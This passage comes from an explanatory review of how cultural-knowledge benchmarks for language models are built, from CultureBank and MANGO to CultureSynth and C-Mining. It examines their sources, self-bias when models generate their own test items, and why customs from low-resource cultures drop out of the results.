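| GPT-4 | 66.1 | 75.8 | 67.9 | 65.0 |

Every model does worse on customs drawn from fewer comments. Shi and colleagues expected this, since a custom that few people discuss is probably also rare in training data. But summaries of small clusters may also be noisier or more peculiar, and a model's reply is less likely to entail a peculiar statement even if the model knows the custom.

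A simpler test from the same paper gives some support to this second explanation. Models are asked directly whether most people in the group would agree with the behaviour, and the correct answer is "yes" if the agreement score is above 0.5. GPT-4's macro F1 rose from 56.7 at high support to 58.9 at low support, and GPT-3.5's rose from 63.2 to 65.5. But Llama 2 70B's fell from 67.2 to 44.4, and there are only 70 high-support items, so the two tests don't settle the matter.

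The entailment scores are also close together, with GPT-4 only 3.6 points ahead overall of Llama 2 7B, a far less capable model. This may be partly because GPT-4 often answered with long lists of generic advice. Shi and colleagues found that it could answer direct questions about many cultures but sometimes failed to use that knowledge in its advice, as GPT-3.5 did in the Tokyo restaurant scene. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of answers, two researchers preferred a version of Mixtral trained on CultureBank to GPT-4 in 46% of cases and called 38% a tie. They often found it hard to choose, partly because they didn't come from the cultures concerned.

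### Who is talking

People who post under #cultureshock have usually just encountered something that surprised them. Many are travellers, exchange students or migrants describing a country they didn't grow up in. Shi and colleagues warn that these posts overemphasise striking differences and underrepresent mundane or widely shared customs.

Newcomers may well comment on customs that locals no longer notice, which partly answers Zhou and colleagues' objection to mining. One descriptor, for example, is about Icelandic parents leaving their babies outdoors to nap in the cold, which an Icelander might never think to mention. But what surprises newcomers depends on where they come from. If most of the commenters are used to American restaurants, the collection will have plenty on tipping and free refills, and little on customs that would puzzle a visitor from Ghana.

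The form has no field for the commenter's background. An agreement score of 0.9 for a Japanese custom could mean that nine out of ten Japanese commenters agreed, or that nine out of ten tourists did. The score measures agreement among people who commented in English under two particular hashtags. Shi and colleagues recommend that future datasets record whose perspective a description reflects.

The paper breaks the collection down by topic but not by cultural group, so readers can only estimate the balance between groups from indirect evidence. On average, a group has 16 descriptors from TikTok and 6 from Reddit. Of the 11 sample descriptors in the appendix, 5 are about Americans, including Californians and Alabamians, though the researchers picked these samples by hand. The five Reddit forums with the most relevant comments were AskAnAmerican, france, explainlikeimfive, AskEurope and thenetherlands.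 None is devoted to a country in Asia, Africa or Latin America. The pipeline processes only English, so the French and Dutch forums contribute only their English comments.

Other platforms also cover countries unevenly. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) uses questions that people in 18 countries posted on Yahoo! Answers. Its dataset has 570 questions from the United Kingdom and 526 from India, but 74 from China and 52 each from Thailand and Vietnam.

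The platform also affects the subject matter. Social norms and etiquette make up 12.9% of the TikTok descriptors and 6.5% of the Reddit ones, while food makes up 7.8% on TikTok and 2.2% on Reddit. Nearly 39% of the Reddit descriptors fall under "cultural exchange" or "community and identity", broad topics that are harder to turn into questions with definite answers.

### Recency, disagreement and moderation

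Social media can record customs soon after they change. CultureBank includes comments on the Dutch shift away from cash and a descriptor on mobile payment in Chinese cities. It also keeps the years in which people commented, so a benchmark builder can see when a topic faded, as DVDs did. But fewer comments about a practice don't always mean that fewer people follow it. The TikTok material also stops in August 2023, so testing a model on it in late 2026 means using descriptions of customs that are more than three years old.

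The agreement score is an improvement on collections that state every custom as a plain fact, but it can be hard to interpret. For example, the descriptor that South Africans are frustrated at having to calculate prices and taxes has an agreement score of 0.1. Shi and colleagues read this as a difference of opinion among South Africans. But shops in South Africa normally include tax in the displayed price, so the commenters may have been complaining about shopping in the United States. If so, the low score would mean that adding tax at the till isn't normal in South Africa, since the markers come from a prompt to classify a behaviour as a "norm" or a "taboo". A true-or-false item based on the descriptor would have a doubtful answer under either reading.

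Moderation probably makes the collection less offensive than StereoKG, but it can remove legitimate customs. The keywords include "alcohol", "legal", "safety", "shame" and "slang", which could all easily appear in a description of drinking etiquette or family honour. However, a keyword match only sends a descriptor to human review, and 193 TikTok descriptors about drinking remained after moderation.

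The moderation rules are a bigger concern than the keywords. They require reviewers to remove "very subjective opinions", including negative feelings about something, and very personal experiences. But disagreement about a custom consists of opinions, and Shi and colleagues went to TikTok to find personal experience. Moderation removed roughly a tenth of the TikTok clusters, and it is impossible to tell from the totals how many of those described real customs.

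### Later work

More recent projects also use social media for other purposes. Chakraborty and colleagues found that datasets on cultural safety depend heavily on it, because content moderation models have to learn from harmful language. CultureBank, by contrast, discards comments containing such language.

*Beyond Literal Translation* (2026) starts from posts on Chinese social media, so its material doesn't depend on people explaining China in English. Its benchmark, CULTURE-MT, tests whether an English translation conveys the meaning and cultural resonance of the original, including its symbols and informal style. It doesn't directly test knowledge of customs. *CultureScope* does extract cultural knowledge, in English, Spanish and Chinese, from a broad mix of websites.

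*CultureForest* (2026) takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, the website that Arif and colleagues used, where experts verify the descriptions. It handles variation by determining whether breaking a norm is ever acceptable in the country, whereas CultureBank counts how many commenters agree. It builds each question around at least one norm that is never acceptable to break.

CultureBank is still in use. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept 1,885 of its advice scenarios after filtering for relevance and gave the questions to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from 2026. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, split each reply into separate claims about norms and compared them with the descriptor. At least one claim matched in 81.3% of replies, but on average only 17.2% of the claims in a reply did, or about one in six. These measures differ from the entailment score, so they can't be used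 to judge how much models have improved since 2024.

The claims that didn't match, which account for the low second figure, were not necessarily wrong. A descriptor covers one custom, while a reply to a traveller asking about Japan may include five other pieces of good advice. When Zhang and colleagues had a separate model suggest relevant norms first, the share of matching claims rose to 28.1%, while the share of replies with at least one match hardly changed, at 81.6%. The suggestions seem to have focused the replies more on the expected custom without making the model much more likely to mention it.

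## Having language models write the items

In CultureBank, language models fill in the forms and write the questions, but the customs come from people's posts. A builder can also let a model supply the customs, which removes most of the searching and filtering and works for any country. The builder can ask the model what it knows about a culture, or give it documents, usually from Wikipedia, and have it write questions about them. Builders can also write a few examples by hand and ask the model for more. The model's knowledge limits the test in every case, though not always to the same extent.

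### Asking a model what it knows

For MANGO, Nguyen and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 in two ways. Some prompts name a concept, such as chopsticks, and have the model generate the cultures. Others name a culture, such as Japan, and have it generate the concepts. Asking about every pair of concept and culture would have cost far more, and many pairs make no sense. Each prompt includes five examples from a pool of ten written by people, and each example contrasts two or more cultures. One contrasts the United States and Germany, where cars are described as important, with poorer countries, where they are described as a luxury.

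The answers then become new prompts. The researchers started with 286 places and religions and about 20,000 concepts, and GPT-3.5 added 10,510 cultural labels and 11,256 concepts. The contrasting format may have skewed the results toward the United States, an obvious point of comparison for almost any culture. The United States has 9,097 of the final assertions, about twice as many as any other country.

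MANGO has no source sentences to count, so its closest measure of support is how many times GPT-3.5 produced the same assertion. Each prompt was run five times. The count is somewhat useful, since crowd workers gave the 60,000 most frequent assertions an average of 1.59 out of 2 for cultural relevance, against 1.53 for the whole collection and 1.42 for CANDLE. But a misconception that GPT-3.5 reproduces reliably will also get a high count, and nobody can trace it to a source. MANGO's higher ratings also made no difference in a small test of dialogue replies. People compared 100 pairs of replies, one written with facts from MANGO and the other with facts from CANDLE, and preferred each in 46.0% of cases.

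Single assertions are a poor fit for customs that unfold in steps, such as weddings. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* presents the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph, a method for capturing these customs. Junior Tonga, who led the work, explains the reasoning in *AI models are becoming cultural archives* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, his university in Abu Dhabi. He says that people use their culture to infer what happened before an event and what will come next, and that models trained on people's writing may have picked up similar patterns.

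Each assertion in the graph links two actions by one of five relations. These cover what a person needs to do before the action, what they will want to do next, how the action affects them, what other people will want to do next, and how the action affects those people. For example, "If someone gives a gift, they get thanked" describes an effect on the person acting. Assertions form a chain when the second action of one is the first action of the next.

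GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first writes assertions about a country and one of 65 everyday subtopics, such as breakfast or wedding clothes. When an assertion says that one action follows another, the model fills in the steps between them and continues from the later action. If a new action has a similarity above 0.8 to one already in the graph of actions, the software reuses the old one. Three rounds produced 37,363 assertions in English and 16,709 in local languages, covering five countries.

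For each country, two native speakers who had lived there for at least ten years rated a sample. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers when they were asked whether an assertion was specific to the country, whether it was correct, and whether a chain was coherent.

| Country and prompt language | Specific | Correct | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 40.0 | 96.6 | 82.9 |
| China, English | 80.8 | 86.9 | 70.2 |
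| China, Chinese | 59.1 | 85.2 | 59.9 |
| Egypt, English | 56.9 | 89.2 | 96.1 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 13.4 | 82.8 | 89.9 |
| Japan, English | 72.7 | 88.3 | 42.9 |
| Japan, Japanese | 55.9 | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Indonesia, English | 40.0 | 81.0 | 72.2 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 42.1 | 70.7 | 73.9 |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o represents these cultures better in English than in their own languages. Raters judged the English chains more correct for all four non-English-speaking countries, and more specific for all but Indonesia. The coherence ratings don't support the conclusion. English chains were more coherent for China and Egypt but less coherent for Japan and Indonesia, and the four-country average is slightly higher in the local languages (71.9 against 70.4). Chain length may explain part of this, since the English chains about Japan average 18 links and the Japanese ones 4. But the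 English chains about Egypt are nearly as long, and the raters found almost all of them coherent.

For a cultural benchmark, specificity matters more than correctness, which is easy to achieve. "Before cooking a meal, a person needs to gather ingredients" is correct in every country. If the sample is representative, only about 630 of GPT-4o's 4,721 Arabic assertions about Egypt are specific to that country. This may be partly because the prompts were in Modern Standard Arabic, a formal language that Egyptians seldom speak at home.

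The researchers also put parts of the graph into the prompts of a dozen small open models, then gave the models two sets of three-option questions written by people. The most helpful material raised average accuracy by 1.2 points on the Indonesian set and 0.4 points on the Arab set. Results varied widely between models. With Arabic assertions in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.3% to 59.6% on the Arab questions, while a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to follow instructions fell from 57.3% to 42.9%.

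Local-language material helped most with these questions, although the native speakers had generally rated it lower. The Arab set covers 13 countries, and few of the Arabic assertions were specific even to Egypt, so Qwen's gain may have come more from seeing relevant Arabic text than from learning any Egyptian custom. The graph was more useful for writing stories in English. Adding a chain to the prompt raised human ratings of the cultural relevance of Llama 3.1 8B's stories by an average of 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. Its Arabic stories about Egypt didn't improve.

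### Extracted and generated assertions compared

GPT-4o's generic assertions have a precedent in CANDLE, which in 2022 asked GPT-3 for 20 short sentences on topics such as notable clothing in China. The prompts covered 196 countries and 14 religions, and running each one ten times produced 188,061 different sentences. Crowd workers rated 500 of these and 500 of CANDLE's own sentences on scales from 0 to 2. CANDLE also tested whether GPT-3 could guess the country from each set of sentences.

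| Measure | CANDLE | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Commonality | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Distinctiveness | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Countries guessed correctly | 75.4% | 58.2% |

CANDLE's and GPT-3's sentences were equally plausible, but GPT-3's did less to distinguish one country from another. For example, CANDLE includes a sentence about the red dress of a traditional Chinese bride, while GPT-3 wrote that people in China wear coats and scarves to keep warm in winter. The gap was widest for drinks, where GPT-3 identified 30% of countries from its own sentences and 74% from CANDLE's. For traditions, it did slightly better with its own sentences, identifying 84% of countries compared with 80% from CANDLE's.

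The guessing game gave CANDLE an advantage. It used the five CANDLE assertions with the highest interestingness scores, a score that is higher for distinctive assertions. GPT-3's five were the ones it had repeated most often, which were probably among its blandest. The distinctiveness ratings are better evidence because they didn't depend on this choice of assertions.

Like GPT-3, GPT-4o made over-general statements. Native speakers judged that 60% of its assertions about England were not specific to the country, and in the study of film plots, its rules were less specific to a culture than the ones people wrote. The leading models of late 2026 know far more than GPT-4o, but more knowledge doesn't automatically solve the problem. A model that knows a great deal about England can still answer a request for English breakfast habits with true statements about things that people do everywhere.

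### Writing questions from retrieved documents

*CultureSynth* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had models write questions from facts in Wikipedia rather than from memory. To choose topics, it merged five library classification systems, including Dewey and its Chinese and Japanese counterparts, into 12 topics and 130 subtopics. GPT-4, prompted to act as a local expert, then divided these into more than 300 narrower topics and over 1,000 keywords per language on average.

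Software looks up each keyword in English and in the local language. A model discards pages that are off topic or have no cultural content, and lists the facts on the remaining pages. For each fact, it writes a question in the local language, then answers it in the role of an expert. This produced 19,360 question-and-answer pairs in seven languages, of which 4,149 are public. Library systems cover the subjects people write books about, so the topics include law, medicine and political science. Everyday manners probably get less space than they would in a list of topics drawn from daily life.

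Two native speakers per language checked 120 pairs. They found 95.8% of the questions clear and 83.9% culturally relevant. Relevance was 95.0% in Spanish and 92.4% in Chinese, but only 71.4% in Arabic and 67.3% in Korean, even though the criterion was generous. A question passed if its answer would differ between cultures or if it mentioned anything specific to one. The raters gave 98.8% of the answers at least 4 out of 5, but they were comparing them with the Wikipedia text, so the score measures how well the answers follow Wikipedia. An answer that repeated an error from the page could still score well.

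To score a model, a judge model compares its answer with one from Gemma 2 27B, using the written answer as a reference. The result is a net win rate,

$$\text{net win rate} = \frac{N_{\text{wins}} - N_{\text{losses}}}{N_{\text{total}}},$$

so zero means that the model did as well as Gemma. These are some of the results, in per cent, for models that are all now out of date:

| Model | Average | Best language | Worst language |
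|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 76.3 | Spanish, 86.1 | Japanese, 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 36.1 | French, 56.4 | Korean, 16.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.3 | Spanish, 36.4 | Korean, −16.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.6 | Spanish, 46.2 | Arabic, −37.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −37.5 | Chinese, −13.7 | Korean, −64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −70.5 | Spanish, −55.3 | Arabic, −87.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −74.5 | Chinese, −32.3 | Japanese, −87.4 |

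Zhang and colleagues interpret the scores as cultural competence, but this makes it hard to explain the low score for Llama 3.1 70B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters as Qwen2.5 3B and scored only four points higher. A judge comparing two long answers can also respond to their length, layout and fluency, and Llama may have lost comparisons more because of these than because of its knowledge of customs.

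### Expanding a few examples

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, tested whether models adapt their answers to a user's country. For one part of their benchmark, the o1-distilled set, they gave o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, a few example questions about a country's food, drinks, traditions and laws, and asked for 50 more. They did this for Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States.

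In one published example, the question is what the most common alcoholic drink is "around here", and the options are rakı and whiskey. Some versions of the prompt add that the user lives in Turkey. A model can then answer correctly by picking the word that looks Turkish, even if it hasn't learned what people in Turkey drink. The sample questions given to the model that writes the items also limit the range of the set, because a model given examples about food and law is unlikely to produce a question about how to address a mother-in-law.

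The same study suggests that anyone generating items has to name the country, but that doing so makes a model's writing more uniform. GPT-4o, asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, answers orange, but if the question mentions Japan it correctly answers green. To measure uniformity, the researchers had models respond 30 times to each of 24 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a bedtime story, and compared the responses. Stating the user's country raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. A model acting as judge also rated the responses as more stereotypical.

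Builders can try to counter this by choosing better seeds, the terms or examples that a model starts from. *C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models choosing their own seeds drift towards famous symbols, and selects seeds by calculation instead. The method depends on multilingual embeddings. In these, pages about mathematics lie close together whatever their language, while pages about *jianghu*, a Chinese term for a social world with its own moral order, lie among other Chinese pages.

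The software first removes Wikipedia entries that are mere dates or measurements, entries unlike their neighbours, and pages whose paragraphs have little to do with one another. It then pools the remaining entries from all languages and clusters them. A cluster $G$ supplies seeds if it has at least five entries and one language $l$ dominates it:

$$\gamma(G, l) = \frac{\text{entries in } G \text{ written in } l}{\text{all entries in } G} > 0.8$$

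A cluster with 17 Japanese entries out of 20 (0.85) passes, while one with 15 (0.75) fails. The researchers estimate that finding seeds among a million entries costs about $11, compared with $1,750 using a language model and over $50,000 using people. Language experts also rated the seeds as more culturally specific than material from CultureAtlas in all six languages tested.

A cluster dominated by one language isn't necessarily about culture. Pages about minor railway stations in Japan, for example, could form a mostly Japanese cluster. A custom that several peoples share and write about would fail the test, much as it scores low for distinctiveness in CANDLE. A mostly Spanish cluster also doesn't show whether a custom is Mexican or Argentine.

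Zeng and colleagues used the seeds to generate training data, not a benchmark, but their experiment suggests that the choice of seeds matters. They had a large Qwen model write 50,000 exercises from the seeds, and training Qwen3-32B on these exercises raised its score on a hard version of CulturalBench from 44.6% to 47.0%. With randomly chosen Wikipedia seeds, the score fell to 43.3%. Random seeds also lowered the score on a second benchmark but raised it on two others.

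### When a model helps to set its own test

Even with better seeds, a model can't list a custom it never learned. Suppose a country has 1,000 customs and model A has learned 300 of them. A test built from A's list has 300 items, and A gets all of them right. Model B has learned 400 customs, but only 150 of them are on A's list, so B scores 50%. A ranks far above B, although B has learned more customs. The test also leaves out the 700 customs that A hasn't learned, so A's score doesn't reflect that gap.

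If the model that writes the items puts a false claim about a wedding in the answer key, it will be marked right for repeating the claim, and a better-informed model will be marked wrong. *Silencer* (2025) examines whether models score higher than they should on benchmarks they generated, and treats questions and labels as separate parts of the benchmark in its analysis.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured such favouritism in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, all three translated every text into English, and the model that wrote a text ranked the translations from 1 (best) to 3. The self-bias of a model $M$ is its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests:

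$$\text{bias}_M = \theta_{M,M} - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|-1}\sum_{o \neq M} \theta_{M,o}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of models and $\theta_{M,o}$ is the average rank of model $M$ on model $o$'s test. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own test, 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's. Its bias is therefore $1.12 - 1.67 = -0.55$, where a negative number means that a model ranked better on its own test than on the others' tests. The biases for Gemini and GPT-4.1 were −0.26 and −0.29, and each model came first on its own test.

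The bias came partly from the texts and partly from the judging. When independent software scored the translations, GPT-4.1's bias was still −0.24, so most of that bias seems to have come from the texts. Claude's shrank to −0.09. Most multiple-choice tests of culture have a fixed answer key and need no judge, so these smaller figures are the closer comparison. It is still only an analogy, since translating a text isn't the same as knowing a custom.

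Self-bias was worst in languages with little text. It ranged from −0.20 to −0.62 for translation from Bemba, a language of Zambia, compared with −0.15 to 0.14 for translation into Bemba, where the models wrote the source texts in English. Xu and colleagues attribute this to repetitive writing. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts broke down into repeated phrases, and Gemini translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. Choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias for all three models. Chatbot prompts showed a similar pattern. Gemini and Claude had almost no self-bias in English or Korean but did in Bemba, while GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in all three languages. Benchmark builders have the fewest alternatives to generated items for lower-resource cultures, so they are likely to rely on a model where this bias is greatest.

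The cultural benchmarks have similar weaknesses. In CultureSynth, GPT-4 chose the keywords, and the first judge was ChatGPT-4o, which also ranked first. When the researchers repeated the scoring with a Qwen judge, the two judges agreed on 85% of comparisons. The Qwen judge also put ChatGPT-4o ahead of Qwen2.5 72B, so a judge's bias toward its own model family can't alone explain the order of those two models. But both judges come from the families that took the top two places, and a judge from a third family would have been a better check. Veselovsky and colleagues' benchmark has a small but clear circularity. They took common first names from a website, but it had no entries for Bangladesh, so they got those names from GPT-4o, which was also one of the seven models they tested.

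### What retrieval and native review can fix

Retrieval can reduce circularity by supplying facts from outside the model, and native speakers can catch the remaining errors. The high marks for CultureSynth's answers suggest that retrieval improves accuracy, but it does less for coverage if a model decides what to look up. A Korean custom that GPT-4 left off its keyword list is never searched for, even if Wikipedia has a good page on it.

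Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *UPDESH*, avoided this problem by starting from Wikipedia's own categories. They followed the categories for Indian culture and Indian culture by state two to three levels down, sampled 26,800 items on subjects such as festivals, cuisine and religious practices, and had a model write questions that take several steps of reasoning. They used the method to make training data in 13 Indian languages and English, but a benchmark builder could use it too. The questions are then limited by what Wikipedia covers instead of what the model remembers, and the researchers acknowledge that this may favour well-documented urban practices over those of rural and minority communities. Using Wikipedia also can't make up for a model's weak command of a language. When the model translated English into Assamese, it often wrote Bengali instead.

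Native speakers reviewed 2,000 of the generated items in five of the languages and gave the lowest score in only 27 of about 10,000 ratings. Cheaper reviewers may not be able to replace them. GPT-4o's ratings of the same items agreed with the human ratings 96% to 98% of the time on toxic content, but only 45% to 60% of the time on matters such as fluency.

Native review works less well as a remedy when most of the items are poor. If the builders of the knowledge graph had kept only the Arabic assertions that raters found specific to Egypt, they would have discarded about seven out of eight. Reviewers who can only accept or reject items also can't add customs that the model left out, so benchmark builders have to ask for them, as Stepanyan and colleagues did for SCALE.

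## Why higher-resource cultures dominate the results

Customs drop out at several points between daily life and a benchmark score. Someone has to write the custom down in a language the builder's software can process. The text describing it has to pass the filters, a person may have to confirm it, and the resulting item has to carry some weight in the average. A culture with little text tends to lose a larger share of its customs at each point, so a finished benchmark can cover cultures less evenly than the web it came from.

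### What people write down, and in which language

Even a language with plenty of text may have little of the kind that cultural benchmarks need. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) describes a Persian corpus of 72.9 billion tokens, but notes that news, blogs and web pages can dominate such collections while private dialogue and regional usage remain sparse. The shortage of private dialogue matters because people pass on many of their customs that way.

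News text is also scarce in smaller languages. *Infini-News* (2026) covers 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. English, Spanish, Russian, German and Italian each contribute millions of articles a month. The five low-resource languages in the same comparison contribute ten thousand to a million times fewer, and in some months none.

When few people write in a language online, a handful of publishers can supply much of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that in FineWeb-2, a multilingual training corpus, state media account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 6.8% of the Khmer pages, compared with 0.2% of the Chinese pages. A benchmark builder who collects descriptions of customs from Uyghur pages will therefore get many that governments chose to publish.

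The table compares how languages are represented in Wikipedia and in Common Crawl, the source of both C4 and FineWeb-2. The crawl shares for English, Turkish and Arabic come from Mortazavi and colleagues, who used the July 2026 crawl. The other crawl shares come from *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark. The Wikipedia figures are for December 2026.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Wikipedia articles | Active editors |
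|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40.58% | 7,274,000 | 252,000 |
| Turkish | 1.35% | 712,000 | 4,000 |
| Czech | 1.15% | 604,000 | 4,700 |
| Indonesian | 1.10% | 807,000 | 4,800 |
| Korean | 0.84% | 776,000 | 5,100 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 1,342,000 | 5,400 |
| Kyrgyz | 0.013% | 78,000 | 500 |

Speaker numbers don't explain these shares. Arabic has several times as many speakers as Turkish but half as many pages. According to Common Crawl, a typical crawl has more than two billion pages, so English would have about 810 million, Kyrgyz about 260,000 and Khmer, at 0.009%, about 180,000. CANDLE produced 8,800 final food clusters from 365 million English pages. At that rate, 180,000 Khmer pages would produce about four.

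Common Crawl may exaggerate the share of English. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates in *www state of multilingualism* that English makes up 20% of web pages and Chinese 19%. If that estimate is right, English's share of the crawl is double its share of the web, even before benchmark builders start work. One possible reason is that Common Crawl's software prioritises addresses near the centre of the web's network of links, which could well favour English. Counting methods differ, though, and some of these figures are estimates.

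A language's share of web pages is also an imperfect guide to how much text exists about a culture. Tagalog has only 0.010% of pages, and *M-GATE* attributes this to the Philippine internet being mostly in English. An English-only extractor can still find Filipino bloggers describing their own customs, but it will find far fewer Cambodians doing so, because they write online mainly in Khmer.

### What an English-only extractor misses

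A 2018 study of 40 Wikipedia editions estimated how much of this local material exists and how much of it reaches English. For each edition, software looked for articles about the places where people speak the language. It accepted articles with coordinates in those places or with the name of the place, people or language in the title, then added articles from related categories if at least 15% of their links led to articles already accepted. Human raters checked samples, and the average F-score was 0.92.

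On average, about a quarter of each language edition covered its own cultural context. The share was 49.2% in Japanese and 46.8% in English, but only 0.1% in Waray, a language of the Philippines. "Cultural context" here includes small towns, companies and basketball players, so customs account for only part of it.

Other editions covered this local material very unevenly. The English edition had an article on 33.7% of another edition's local topics on average (median 28.3%), while other editions had barely 5% of the English or German edition's local articles. An extractor limited to English Wikipedia would therefore miss about two-thirds of the other editions' local topics. The third it could find is presumably weighted towards topics that interest outsiders.

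In absolute numbers, English-only extraction misses far more about Japan than about Kenya or Tanzania, because the Japanese edition has far more local articles than the Swahili one. In the 2015 data, the Japanese edition had about 479,000 local articles, and 75.9% of them (roughly 364,000) had no counterpart in any other language. The Swahili edition had about 5,300, of which about 2,500 had no counterpart. Adding local-language pages to a benchmark would reduce the lead of English-speaking countries, but it could widen Japan's lead over East Africa.

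### Articles that nobody local wrote

Article counts can also overstate how much a community has written. The Waray Wikipedia has 1.27 million articles, more than the Portuguese one, but only about 80 active editors. Bots wrote most of it, which explains why so little of it is about the region where people speak Waray.

Swahili Wikipedia has grown from 29,000 articles in 2015 to 140,000. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) reports an audit of 889 articles across many Wikipedia editions, which flagged any article that was made with Wikipedia's translation tool or written mostly by accounts with bot-like names. The audit flagged 41.5% of articles in Swahili (44 of 106), 15% in Hindi, 13% in Vietnamese, and 7% or less in most European editions.

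A flagged article isn't necessarily bad, since a careful editor may have corrected the translation. The audit also can't detect text copied from an outside translation program. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports a harsher estimate from volunteers who work on four African-language editions. They said that between 40% and 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. In Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, the magazine's own audit found machine-translated passages in more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences.

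*Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automatic writing for Wikipedia, notes that editors in lower-resourced languages struggle to find source material in their own language, which gives them a reason to translate. But better translation software has helped the larger communities most. After neural machine translation reached more than 100 Wikipedia editions, well-resourced communities gained three to four times as much as mid-sized ones.

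Translated articles are a particular problem for pipelines such as CultureAtlas that translate local-language pages into English. If a Swahili page began as an English one, translating it back recovers the original content with some added errors, and the pipeline records a second, apparently local source for the same claim. It is unclear how often this happens. In the 2026 audit, leaving out the flagged articles barely changed the measured difference in how editions describe religion (0.034 became 0.032). But the audit compared articles on the same concepts, so it couldn't show how many local customs each edition contains.

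### A minimum of five mentions

Builders often require several mentions of a custom before they accept it. CANDLE requires three sentences and CultureBank five comments. Customs from cultures with little text online are therefore much less likely to be included.

Suppose that people mention a custom at random, independently of one another, and $\lambda$ times on average in a corpus of a given size. The number of mentions $N$ then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of reaching five is

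$$P(N \ge 5) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}$$

A custom with an average of 20 mentions survives 99.998% of the time, while one with an average of two has a $1 - 7e^{-2}$, or 5.3%, chance, because the sum is exactly 7. The table shows how many customs survive various minimums in two invented countries with 1,000 customs each, where the first has ten times as much text as the second.

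| Minimum number of mentions | Average of 20 mentions | Average of 2 mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 865 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 323 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 53 |
| 10 | 995 | 0 |

If a custom must be mentioned at least five times to be included, a country with ten times as much text as another ends up with nearly twenty times as many customs. If a single mention were enough, the two countries would have almost the same number.

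Real customs don't all get the same attention, which changes the result. Suppose half of each country's customs are famous and get seven times as many mentions as the other half. In the first country, famous customs then average 35 mentions and the others 5. In the second, the averages are 3.5 and 0.5. The first country keeps about 780 customs and the second about 137, a gap of less than sixfold. If only one mention were required, the figures would be 997 and 682, so most of the gap still comes from requiring more than one. Nearly all of the second country's 137 customs come from its famous half, so the benchmark represents that country by the customs outsiders are most likely to know already.

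Mentions aren't independent either. Five websites may copy one travel article, so a custom can reach the minimum number of mentions even if only one author described it. Lowering the minimum may let in more bad entries, because repetition helps to filter them out, as it did in StereoKG.

### What annotators can verify

Native speakers could confirm customs that would otherwise be dropped for lack of support, but builders can't always find them. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a very large multilingual corpus, native or fluent speakers inspected text in 23 languages. They read between 50 and 1,000 documents per language, depending on how many annotators were available. They found that the Bosnian data was mostly Serbian and that the Asturian data often contained Spanish. A builder who trusted the language labels would have mistaken Serbian customs for Bosnian ones.

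One annotator per language isn't enough to rely on. Of two people who checked Czech, one judged 34% of the text unnatural and the other 1%, so with a single annotator the corpus's apparent quality would have depended on who checked it. Where a language has only one available reader, researchers can't detect this kind of disagreement.

Labelled data can be scarce even where text is not, which is why Mortazavi and colleagues call Persian "annotation-scarce". They compared the amount of labelled data in Persian and English, relative to each language's presence on the web. Persian had fairly good coverage for grammar and for names in news text, but fell short on natural language inference. CANDLE and CultureAtlas both sort sentences with models trained for natural language inference, so anyone building similar filters for Persian pages would have relatively little data to train or test them on.

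If nobody can check an item, a benchmark builder has to drop it or keep it unchecked. Dropping such items leaves even fewer for the cultures that already have the fewest, while keeping them concentrates errors in the items for those same cultures.

### Groups named and items per group

CultureAtlas shows that the number of groups in a dataset is a poor measure of coverage. Fung and colleagues report 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups, against 145 for CANDLE. But the CultureAtlas test set has 10,000 items, so even if every item concerned an ethnolinguistic group and the items were divided equally, each group would have fewer than four.

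The appendix gives counts for fewer than 200 of the groups, ranging from 6 to 145, with the Medumba of Cameroon having the most. The Hittites, whose empire fell more than 3,000 years ago, have 70, while the Igbo, who number in the tens of millions, have 38. Population size had little influence on these counts. A folk group with one long, detailed Wikipedia page can have a higher count than a large nation that its pages mention only in passing.

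A second list counts statements by country, for places below the national level such as provinces and cities:

| Country | Documents | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,452 | 42,400 |
| India | 847 | 18,400 |
| Italy | 560 | 8,500 |
| Indonesia | 364 | 6,400 |
| Kenya | 61 | 600 |
| Bhutan | 53 | 300 |
| Laos | 80 | 200 |
| Iran | 22 | 100 |
| Guatemala, Iceland, Jamaica, Syria | 0 | 0 |

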